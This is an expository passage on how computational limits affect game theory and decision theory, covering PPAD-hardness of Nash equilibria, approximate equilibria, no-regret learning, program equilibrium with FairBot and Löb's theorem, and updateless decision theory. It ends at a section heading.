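Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a logical inductor's prices exist, but the algorithm has to find them by trying one list of prices after another. Game theory has the same gap between proving that a solution exists and finding it. In 1951 John Nash used Brouwer's theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Economists use this equilibrium to predict how bidders, firms and voters will behave, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

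### A two-by-two game

In Matching Pennies, Rita and Carl each choose heads or tails at the same time. Rita wins a dollar if the choices match, and Carl wins a dollar if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would rather have chosen the other side. The players can also use mixed strategies, which give each action a probability. If both choose heads half the time, neither can do better by changing, so these strategies are a Nash equilibrium.

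Now suppose Rita's prize for matching on heads rises to $3. Each cell lists Rita's prize and then Carl's.

| | Carl plays heads | Carl plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Rita plays heads | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Rita plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Carl plays heads with probability q, Rita expects 3q from heads and 1 − q from tails. These are equal at q = ¼. At any other q, Rita would always choose the better side, and Carl would respond by avoiding it. Carl's prizes have not changed, so Rita still plays heads half the time, and the new prize changes only Carl's behaviour.

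Nash's proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies. The rule raises each action's probability by the amount, if any, that the player would gain by always taking that action instead of following the current mix. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Brouwer's theorem implies that the rule leaves some set of strategies unchanged. In that set, every player uses at least one action that does no better than the player's average, so the rule adds nothing to its probability. If another action offered a gain, rescaling would lower the first action's probability. Since the probabilities don't change, no action offers a gain, and the strategies are an equilibrium.

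Applying the rule repeatedly does not lead to the equilibrium. In the original game, if Rita starts at 50% heads and Carl at 60%, the rule moves Rita to 54.5% and leaves Carl at 60%. After that, both keep moving and spiral away from the equilibrium.

A slower method always works for two players. It involves guessing which actions each player uses in equilibrium, solving linear equations for the probabilities, and checking the result. With 50 actions each, there are about 10³⁰ possible guesses. The hard cases are games that are not zero-sum, because when one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

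### The end of the line

The usual way to show that a problem like this is hard is to prove it NP-complete. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that finding an equilibrium cannot be NP-complete, because the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. In 1991 Christos Papadimitriou introduced a separate class, PPAD, for problems whose solutions must exist for a particular reason.

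The End of the Line problem can be described with 2¹⁰⁰ numbered houses and two short programs. One program takes a house's number and returns the next house, and the other returns the previous one. House A links to house B if the first program returns B for A and the second returns A for B. Each house therefore has at most one link in and one link out, so the houses form lines and loops. House 0 has a link out but no link in, so it starts a line, and that line must end somewhere. The problem is to find that end, or either end of any other line. Following the line from house 0 could take nearly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for any computer.

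PPAD consists of the problems that a polynomial-time program can translate into End of the Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End of the Line also translates into it, so a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other. If P = NP, every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time, as *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) points out. The main evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that, under cryptographic assumptions, the class has no polynomial-time algorithms.

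Finding a two-player equilibrium is in PPAD because the older Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one by following a line of this kind. Papadimitriou conjectured that the problem is also PPAD-complete. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the burst of papers that confirmed this more than a decade later. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved PPAD-completeness for four players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two.

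The proofs use a game whose players act as parts of a computer. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and the probability of choosing 1 represents a number. To copy Uma's number, u, to Vera, the game includes a third player, Will. Will can play 0, which pays him a dollar if Uma plays 1, or play 1, which pays him a dollar if Vera plays 1. Vera wins a dollar if she chooses differently from Will. If Vera's number were above u, Will would always play 1, so Vera would always play 0 and her number would be 0. If it were below u, Will would always play 0 and Vera's number would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the two numbers are equal in every equilibrium. Similar groups of players can add numbers and carry out logical operations, so a large enough game can simulate the two programs in End of the Line.

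### Whether players can get there

An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if the players have some way of reaching it. They might calculate it, or arrive at it by trial and error, imitation or the adjustment of prices. A computer could simulate any of these processes, unless people or markets have computing power that machines lack. If a process reached equilibrium quickly in every game, simulating it would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. So if PPAD is hard, players in some games will not reach equilibrium in any reasonable time, whatever they do. As the computer scientist Kamal Jain said, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." Bossaerts and colleagues used the same reasoning against the idea that people act as if they maximised expected utility.

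The objection also applies to competitive markets. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, show that computing equilibrium prices is PPAD-hard in the Arrow–Debreu model, the standard mathematical model of a market economy. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* defends the relevance of such theorems to economics, arguing that if the existence of equilibria is relevant to debates about free markets, the difficulty of finding them should be too.

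Defenders of equilibrium reply that real games are small or have helpful structure. If two players have ten actions each, there are only about a million combinations of the sets of actions they might use, and a laptop can check them quickly. In other games, a player's payoff depends only on how many others choose each action, as when commuters choose between routes. Zhengyang Liu's *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) explains that if the number of routes is fixed, polynomial-time methods can find strategies from which nobody gains more than any chosen small amount by switching. But Liu proves, under an assumption discussed below, that with n commuters, three routes and an allowed gain of 1/n of the payoff range, the time needed grows faster than any polynomial.

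Chen and colleagues show that even after small random changes to the payoffs, no method for finding an equilibrium is fast on average for every game, unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised method. This rules out one version of the idea that hard games are rare accidents, like the contrived inputs that slow down the simplex method.

The objection seems decisive against the general claim that players will find an equilibrium in whatever game they face. It is much weaker against claims about a particular game. But an economist who predicts that a certain market will be in equilibrium needs a reason to think an equilibrium is easy to find in that market.

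### Approximate equilibria

Players may only need to come close to an equilibrium. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching.

For two players, an approximate equilibrium with ε = ½ is easy to find. Rita picks any action i, Carl finds his best reply j, and Rita finds her best reply k to j. Carl then plays j, and Rita tosses a coin to choose between i and k. Each player's action is a best reply half the time, so neither can gain more than ½ by switching. Better methods reduced the figure to 0.3393 in 2008 and later to about ⅓. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095 in October 2026. In a game with prizes of up to $100, a player might still gain about $31 by switching.

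Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta published a method in 2003 that works for any ε. If each player draws a list of about 12 ln n/ε² actions at random from an equilibrium strategy, where n is the number of actions available, and mixes evenly over the list, some pair of lists is an ε-approximate equilibrium. A program can try all lists of that length in n^O(log n) steps. This is quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential for large n. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the lists have 5,527 entries and there are about 10⁴³⁰ pairs, compared with 10⁶⁰ combinations for the exact method described earlier. At this ε, the approximate method has fewer cases to try only above roughly 40,000 actions, when both methods have more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰.

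*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proved that, for some small constant ε, no method can find an ε-approximate equilibrium of a game with N actions in much less than N^(log₂ N) steps, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. That hypothesis states that End of the Line takes exponential time in the size m of the two programs, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinstein turns a problem of size m into a game with about N = 2^√m actions. Since log₂ N is about √m, N^(log₂ N) is about 2^m, so a much faster method would solve End of the Line faster than the hypothesis allows.

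The known guarantees get weaker as the number of players grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves under the same hypothesis that this is unavoidable. For every ε below 1, there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time method can guarantee an ε-approximate equilibrium, even if the method has to satisfy only a small fraction of the players.

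The ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, but the version for PPAD was not. Deng and colleagues note that the new 3-SAT algorithms reduce the exponent only by logarithmic factors, which the PPAD version already allows. Still, the case for the PPAD version is now weaker. In 2016 Rubinstein supported it by citing the wide use of the ordinary hypothesis, along with proofs that End of the Line takes exponential time for any method that runs the two programs without looking inside them. The same kind of proof exists for 3-SAT, where a method that can only test assignments needs about 2ⁿ tests. The new algorithms do better because they use the clauses, and a future method for End of the Line might similarly do better by looking inside the two programs.

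Other work that autumn strengthened the theory. Deng and colleagues report that OpenAI proved the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Earlier work had shown that, if the conjecture holds, it is PPAD-hard to find strategies that approximately satisfy even most players in certain large games where each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. The PPAD-completeness of finding an exact equilibrium never depended on either exponential-time hypothesis.

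### Cooperation between players who cannot count

Limits on computation can change the standard prediction as well as make it hard to reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

Suppose the players know they will play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, defecting always scores more, so both will defect whatever happened before. Defecting in round 99 therefore can't lower their scores in round 100, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In every equilibrium between players with no computational limits, both defect throughout and score 100 points each.

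Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that this changes if the players are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move and, for each possible move by the opponent, which state comes next. One two-state automaton cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Against it, the only way to earn more than by always cooperating is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, because any earlier defection loses at least as many points as it gains. But an automaton needs 100 states to do that. With fewer, it must return to an earlier state while the opponent is still cooperating, and then it repeats the same cooperative moves and never defects. If each player has between 2 and 99 states, two copies of the two-state automaton are therefore in equilibrium, and both earn 300 points.

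Taken literally, this limit is unrealistic, since a counter that goes up to 100 fits into seven bits of memory. Neyman's more general theorem is less open to this objection because it allows many more states. If the number of rounds, T, is large enough, players can come close to full cooperation in equilibrium even with T² states, or any other fixed power of T. With about 2^T states, an automaton can carry out every possible plan, and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome.

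In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's machine games, each player chooses a program, and the payoff depends on the outcome and on how much computation the program uses. If keeping count of the rounds lowers a player's payoff by more than the 2 points gained by defecting in the last round, the players can cooperate without any fixed limit on memory.

Deducting points from players' payoffs for computation can also leave a game without any equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Suppose the deduction is slightly larger for a program that makes random choices than for one that always plays the same option. In equilibrium, every option that a player sometimes chooses must do equally well, so a player who randomises could avoid the extra deduction by always choosing one of them. Nobody would therefore randomise, but if both players make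 fixed choices, at least one would do better by switching. Nash's theorem does not apply because it assumes that randomising carries no deduction. Halpern and Pass found conditions that restore equilibrium, such as removing the deduction for randomising.

### Equal computing power and the no-trade theorem

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that, under certain conditions, rational traders who start from the same prior will not trade just because they have different information. If someone offers to sell you a share for $10, the offer suggests that the seller knows something bad about it, so you should refuse. Li and Deng (2025) argue in *Will AI Trade?* that limits on computation can reverse the usual explanation that people trade because they differ.

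In Li and Deng's model, two players commit at the start to patterns of actions that they repeat forever, and each receives the long-run average payoff. The length of a player's pattern represents computing power, and each player must use all the computing power they have. Li and Deng treat an equilibrium as the absence of trade and a failure to reach one as trade. They consider patterns whose lengths grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. They prove that the players can then approach an equilibrium in every two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their patterns always differ in length.

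In Matching Pennies, suppose Rita repeats heads-tails and Carl repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each action in one pattern meets each action in the other once, so the patterns work like mixed strategies. Rita could gain only ⅙ per round by switching to another pattern of length two, and longer patterns reduce the possible gain toward zero. If both patterns have the same length, however, they stay aligned, and one player wins no more than half the rounds. That player could win every round by choosing the right reply to each action in the other's pattern.

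The theorem is correct, but it depends heavily on how the model represents computing power. If Carl's pattern is twice as long as Rita's, he can reply to each of her moves, so the game has no equilibrium even though the players are very unequal. Slightly different lengths produce stability only because the stronger player is not allowed to use a shorter pattern. When Li and Deng drop that rule, some player can always gain at least ⅓ in Matching Pennies, whatever the two lengths are. The model also excludes private coin tosses, which would restore the usual equilibrium because no pattern can exploit a player who chooses at random.

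The link to trade is even weaker, because Matching Pennies has no goods, prices or private information, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Players who keep wanting to change their patterns are not making an exchange that both expect to benefit from. The paper gives an example in which limits on computation remove an equilibrium, but it does not overturn Milgrom and Stokey's theorem.

### Learning without regret

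A less ambitious solution avoids the PPAD problem. Each player follows a simple learning rule over many rounds instead of looking for an equilibrium. The standard rule starts by giving all n actions equal weight, and the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies every action's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss measures how badly that action would have done in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is a small constant. This makes the player less likely to choose actions that would have done badly.

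With a suitable η, the player's expected regret against the best single action in hindsight is at most √(T ln n / 2) after T rounds, even if the other players are hostile. The average regret per round is at most √(ln n / 2T). For 100 actions, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 23,000 rounds, or about 2.3 million updates. With 10,000 actions, the number of rounds only doubles. The rule requires players to learn what their other actions would have earned. If they see only their own results, the known guarantees require on the order of n times as many rounds.

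If everyone learns this way, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. The players reach it in polynomial time, so Jain's objection does not apply.

However, a coarse correlated equilibrium can include plainly bad choices. Suppose Rita and Carl want to meet, and they go to a café or a park depending on a coin toss they both see. Meeting is worth 1, but whenever the coin picks the café, Rita takes a needlessly slow route, which lowers her payoff by 0.1. She averages 0.95. If she took the fast route to the café every time, regardless of the coin, she would average only 0.5, because Carl would be in the park half the time. Always going to the park would be no better. She therefore has no regret, although she could average 1 by taking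 the fast route whenever the coin picks the café. More demanding learning rules remove mistakes of this kind and lead to correlated equilibrium, still in polynomial time.

In two-player zero-sum games, no-regret learning does find a Nash equilibrium. If both players' average regret is at most 0.01, their average strategies form a 0.02-approximate equilibrium. Poker programs have used this result. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies a no-regret rule separately at each decision point. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a variant to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁴ decision points. The calculation took about 900 years of processor time. In 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals at the two-player no-limit game.

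The guarantee does not hold with more than two players, but in 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker using similar methods. In 2023 a single program called Student of Games combined regret minimisation with neural networks to play chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. In Diplomacy, a negotiation game for seven players, a program that learns only by playing itself may settle on conventions that people do not share. Meta's Cicero, which reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, therefore used a form of regret minimisation that penalised it for straying too far from how people play.

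## Program equilibrium and updateless decision theory

No-regret learners see one another's past actions but not the reasoning behind them. If the players are computer programs, each can also read the other's source code before it acts, which makes cooperation possible even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. However, the most flexible programs that cooperate this way were first defined with an unlimited search for proofs. The decision theories that grew out of this work also contain a term that nobody knows how to define.

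### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs' text before choosing an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could earn more by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both then cooperate and earn 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so the original programs are in equilibrium.

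This program runs quickly because it can compare two texts in a single pass. Tennenholtz extended the idea to every finite game by giving all players a program that contains an agreed strategy and a punishment for anyone who submits something else. The players can then get any payoffs in equilibrium that they could reach by mixing their actions, as long as each gets at least as much as under the worst punishment. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

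Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so both programs defect even if one player has only added a comment to the code or translated it into another language.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that responds to what its opponent does rather than how the opponent's code is written. FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

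Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first. They cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "φ has a proof", it also proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that means "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Gödel's methods let us write such a sentence in the language of arithmetic.

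1. Suppose ψ has a proof. A mechanical check of that proof can itself be turned into a proof of □ψ. Combining □ψ with ψ gives a proof of φ.
2. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption it also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
4. This is exactly what ψ says, so ψ has a proof, and by step 1 so does φ.

Now let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate. This follows from the source code by reasoning that can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The argument also works if the two programs are written in different languages, since it uses only what each one does when it finds a proof.

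The same theorem can produce defection. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) examined a counterpart to FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of this bot defect against each other, even though it looks more generous than FairBot, because a proof that they defect would make them defect.

### A limit on the length of proofs

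FairBot as defined above is not a usable program. Against an opponent that always defects, no proof of cooperation exists, so a FairBot that goes through all proofs searches forever instead of defecting. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) therefore limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters and has it defect if it finds none.

With a limit of k characters on proof length, Löb's argument may fail because the proof it requires might be too long. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that two limited FairBots would run out of proofs and defect. Critch proved that they cooperate once k is large enough. The notation □ₖφ(k) means "φ(k) has a proof of at most k characters". If the proof system can prove that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k, then φ(k) is provable for every k above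 some threshold.

Step 1 of Löb's proof can now add length, because a proof that another proof exists may be longer than the original. Let E(n) be the length needed to confirm a proof of n characters. The theorem requires k to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because one general argument covers every k, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing that number down. For example, writing a billion takes only 30 binary digits.

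The threshold is a hidden constant. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker bound for one specific proof system, in which E(n) grows no faster than about n¹⁶. This bound is enough for the theorem, but even if every other constant were 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would stay above k until k reached about 3 × 10³². The proof the programs need could be far shorter than the bound suggests. *Math for AI safety* lists calculating an explicit threshold as an open problem.

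Finding the proof is a separate difficulty. The simplest method tries every string of up to k characters, and an alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of length 100 alone. Critch and colleagues point out that the designer can choose the order of the search. Programs that try the right proof first finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that an ordinary computer could run two such programs to mutual cooperation. But then the designer has done the search in advance, as with the bounded-optimal program that prints the answer to a knapsack problem, and an unfamiliar opponent would require a new search.

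### Outcomes that depend on the limit

When FairBot plays against itself, limiting the search changes only the amount of computation needed to reach the answer, if the limit is high enough, but for some other programs it may change the answer.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 points when it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If its search for proofs is unlimited, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against programs that always cooperate.

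To use this test on FairBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, because inconsistent axioms would prove everything, so proving that the search fails would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that it cannot prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot use the additional axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

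A program can in principle check every possible proof of at most k characters to prove that a search failed, but the proof of failure may be longer than k characters. One example is a program that searches within this limit for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proved statement would be false, so no such proof exists. The program therefore defects, and the statement that it will defect is true but can't be proved in k characters or fewer.

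Duclaux and colleagues show that when all of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit, two PrudentBots cooperate if a proof that the relevant search fails fits within k characters, and otherwise they defect. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits, and the answer is tied to an open problem about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no contradiction of up to n characters. PrudentBot could use a higher limit for its second test, but it is not known in general how much higher it would have to be.

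The limit k has no effect when FairBot meets its mirror image. FairBot always defects and the mirror image always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues built their proof system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs always take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit FairBot, so it must be the one that defects. This result settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open.

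### Simulation and language models

A program can also run its opponent instead of proving things about it, an approach that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Two programs that simply simulate each other never finish, but a little randomness fixes this. Suppose a program cooperates immediately with probability 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies the result. Against a copy of itself, the chain of simulations averages 100 levels before it ends in cooperation, and that answer is passed back to the top. An opponent that always defects earns an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 points, so it has no reason to prefer defection. Simulation is much faster than going through all possible proofs, provided the opponent's program is quick to run.

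Language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code, without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked 12 models to predict from the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but a program that relies on such predictions lacks FairBot's guarantee, because an opponent can exploit the errors.

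In another experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and could rewrite them after seeing the opponent's previous version. The first programs inspected the opponent's code the most, while later ones relied mostly on the history of play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs moved toward simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move. Such rules can support cooperation even when players cannot read each other's code, so the experiment is only weak evidence that reading code helps players cooperate. The researchers did not use formal verification.

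By 2026, language models were doing much of the formal work. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. The researchers still had to prove the outcomes of the games, because running the programs' own searches would have been impractical.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Critch uses two FairBots to challenge causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects. Suppose the FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer can affect the other, so the theory seems to recommend printing "defect" and earning 5 points instead of 3. But no program can earn 5 by defecting against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

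Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere, for example in a copy or in someone's prediction. The agent asks which output of that procedure would have the best results overall. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, applies similar reasoning to whole policies, where a policy assigns an action to every possible observation. It selects

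π* = argmax(π) Σ P(w) U(w, π),

where P(w) is the probability of world w before the agent observes anything, and U(w, π) is the utility that would result in that world if the agent's program followed policy π.

In an example by Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks you for $100. After heads, it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that considers only the situation after tails sees a loss of $100 and refuses, while an updateless agent pays because paying was the best policy before the toss.

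Even small problems can have too many policies to compare. Ten yes-or-no observations have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. With two actions available for each combination, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. In many ordinary problems, the agent can choose the best action for each combination separately, which takes only 2,048 evaluations. This method fails in Nesov's example because the payoff after heads depends on the action the policy assigns to tails.

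### If the program had returned something else

The number of policies is the same kind of obstacle as the size of the chess tree. U(w, π) raises a different problem, because the agent's program is fixed and so returns only one answer in a given situation. To evaluate any other answer, the agent must reason about what would follow if a fixed calculation had come out differently. Philosophers call this a logical counterfactual.

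Ordinary "if … then" statements do not work, because in standard logic such a statement is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking $5 would give it $5 and taking $10 would give it nothing. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent found such a proof, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" would be true because the agent wouldn't take the $10. The proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem it exists. An agent with enough computing power finds it and takes the $5, while one that gives up early takes the $10.

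Experts have made the same mistake. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and stated that it would cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough proof-search limit, the program defects against every opponent. If it finds a proof of the condition, it defects, and the condition is then true whatever the opponent does, because the program doesn't cooperate.

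Another definition uses a logical inductor's probabilities conditional on each possible action. These may be badly wrong for actions that the agent is nearly certain not to take, because they rest on almost no evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed changing the output of the decision procedure in a diagram of everything that depends on it. The result is clear for an exact copy of the agent, because the copy's output changes too. They had no general rule for a program that shares half of the agent's code or usually gives the same answers by another method.

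Unlimited computing power would make it possible to compare all 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, but it would not supply the missing definition of U(w, π). Two researchers can disagree about that definition, and no calculation would show who is right. Solomonoff's predictor, by contrast, is uncomputable but has an exact definition, so one can at least say what an approximation should approach.

### When it pays to know less

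Extra computation can also leave an agent worse off by changing what others do. Suppose Rita and Carl each submit a program to divide $10. Each program demands an amount, and both people get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. Rita's program calculates what Carl's will demand and asks for the rest. If Carl expects this, he can submit a program that always demands $9, which leaves Rita with $1. If her program always demanded $5, Carl could get no more than $5. Rita loses $4 because her program can calculate Carl's demand and adjust to it, which gives him no reason to ask for less.

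Committing early is dangerous too, since two programs that always demand $9 both get nothing. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo called such situations commitment races. An updateless agent would decide how to respond to every possible demand before working out the actual one. But to choose well it must estimate which programs it is likely to meet, which also takes computation.

The same difficulty arises with purely mathematical facts. Nesov's example can use a remote digit of π instead of a coin, with even counting as heads and odd as tails. An agent that has not computed the digit can give each case a probability of ½ and adopt the policy of paying. An agent that has already computed the digit and found it odd gives the favourable case a prior probability of zero and refuses to pay. The theory therefore needs a rule for which calculations an agent may do before it fixes its policy. Nobody has found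 a convincing one, and an agent that has done no calculations cannot evaluate policies at all.

### Copies, predictors and everyone else

Proponents argue that functional decision theory is the right standard because agents who follow it do better in problems like these. In Newcomb's problem, a closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the person to take only that box, and an open box contains $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed. But if someone could choose a decision procedure before the prediction, causal decision theory would recommend one that takes only the closed box.

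Supporters can add that a missing definition does not make a theory wrong. Mathematicians used algorithms for centuries before Turing and others defined computation in 1936. This seems a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't make the theory usable as a standard, because we cannot use it to determine which of two decisions was better when the counterfactuals are disputed.

Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally. Once the box is full or empty, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. The disagreement is partly about whether to evaluate a single act or the procedure that produces it, and comparing winnings does not resolve that.

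Cole Wyeth thinks that functional decision theory is probably correct for the problems it addresses, but that it beats causal decision theory in very few of them unless the agents are simple programs that someone can copy exactly. It is hard to work out how one agent's choice is logically connected to another's, and Wyeth expects such connections to weaken quickly between complex neural networks that are not identical. Wyeth also knows of no practical application of any theory for choosing whole policies.

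The connection does not have to be perfect, however. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the other player predicts your choice with accuracy p and then makes the choice it predicted. On average, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating earns more when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. The best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test exceeded that accuracy on short programs, but nobody had designed those programs to mislead it, and predicting a large neural network's behavior from its weights is much harder.

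Many of the gains from readable code don't require a new decision theory. Submitting a program for others to read causally affects what they do, so causal decision theory can recommend submitting FairBot. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues with eight simple programs, full cooperation was possible even when each program had only partial information about its opponent. In one setting, full cooperation first appeared when that information removed 48% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was. The theories disagree mainly about an agent that is still deciding after others have read or predicted it. Wyeth's objection is strongest for such an agent, because the agent needs logical counterfactuals, which nobody has defined.

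## Why the pattern recurs, and when it does harm

Updateless decision theory is unusable mainly because nobody has defined one of its terms. Most of the other theories are well defined but require too much computation. The table lists the main obstacle and one repair for each theory, although several theories face more than one obstacle.

| Theory | What it idealises | Main obstacle | A repair | What the repair gives up |
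|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Time to run every program | Uncomputable | Context tree weighting | Patterns beyond a fixed memory |
| AIXI | Time to predict and plan | Uncomputable | MC-AIXI-CTW | Long plans and complicated environments |
| Universal search and the new 3-SAT algorithms | Constant factors | Fast only asymptotically | Practical SAT solvers | A useful guarantee for every input |
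| Statistical learning theory | Time to find a rule that fits the data | Intractable | Gradient descent on large networks | A guarantee of finding such a rule |
| Shannon's information theory | The observer's computing power | Intractable | Epiplexity | Independence from the machine and the time limit |
| Expected utility theory | Time to draw conclusions and compare plans | Intractable | Savage's small worlds | A rule for choosing what to ignore |
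| Bounded optimality | The designer's search for the program | Intractable | The best list of ready-made components | Better programs that are not on any list |
| Logical induction | The wait for good probabilities | Guaranteed only asymptotically | An auction among hypotheses | Probabilities for all mathematical statements |
| Nash equilibrium | Time to find the equilibrium | Intractable | No-regret learning | Protection against some plainly bad choices |
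| Updateless decision theory | What would follow if a program's answer were different | Unspecified term | Causal decision theory applied to readable programs | Advice for an agent that others have already read |

Each of these repairs gives something up, whereas alpha-beta pruning in chess returns the ideal answer with less computation. Savage's repair also replaces one obstacle with another, since nobody has given a rule for choosing a small world that is precise enough to program.

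### Machine independence and the shortage of lower bounds

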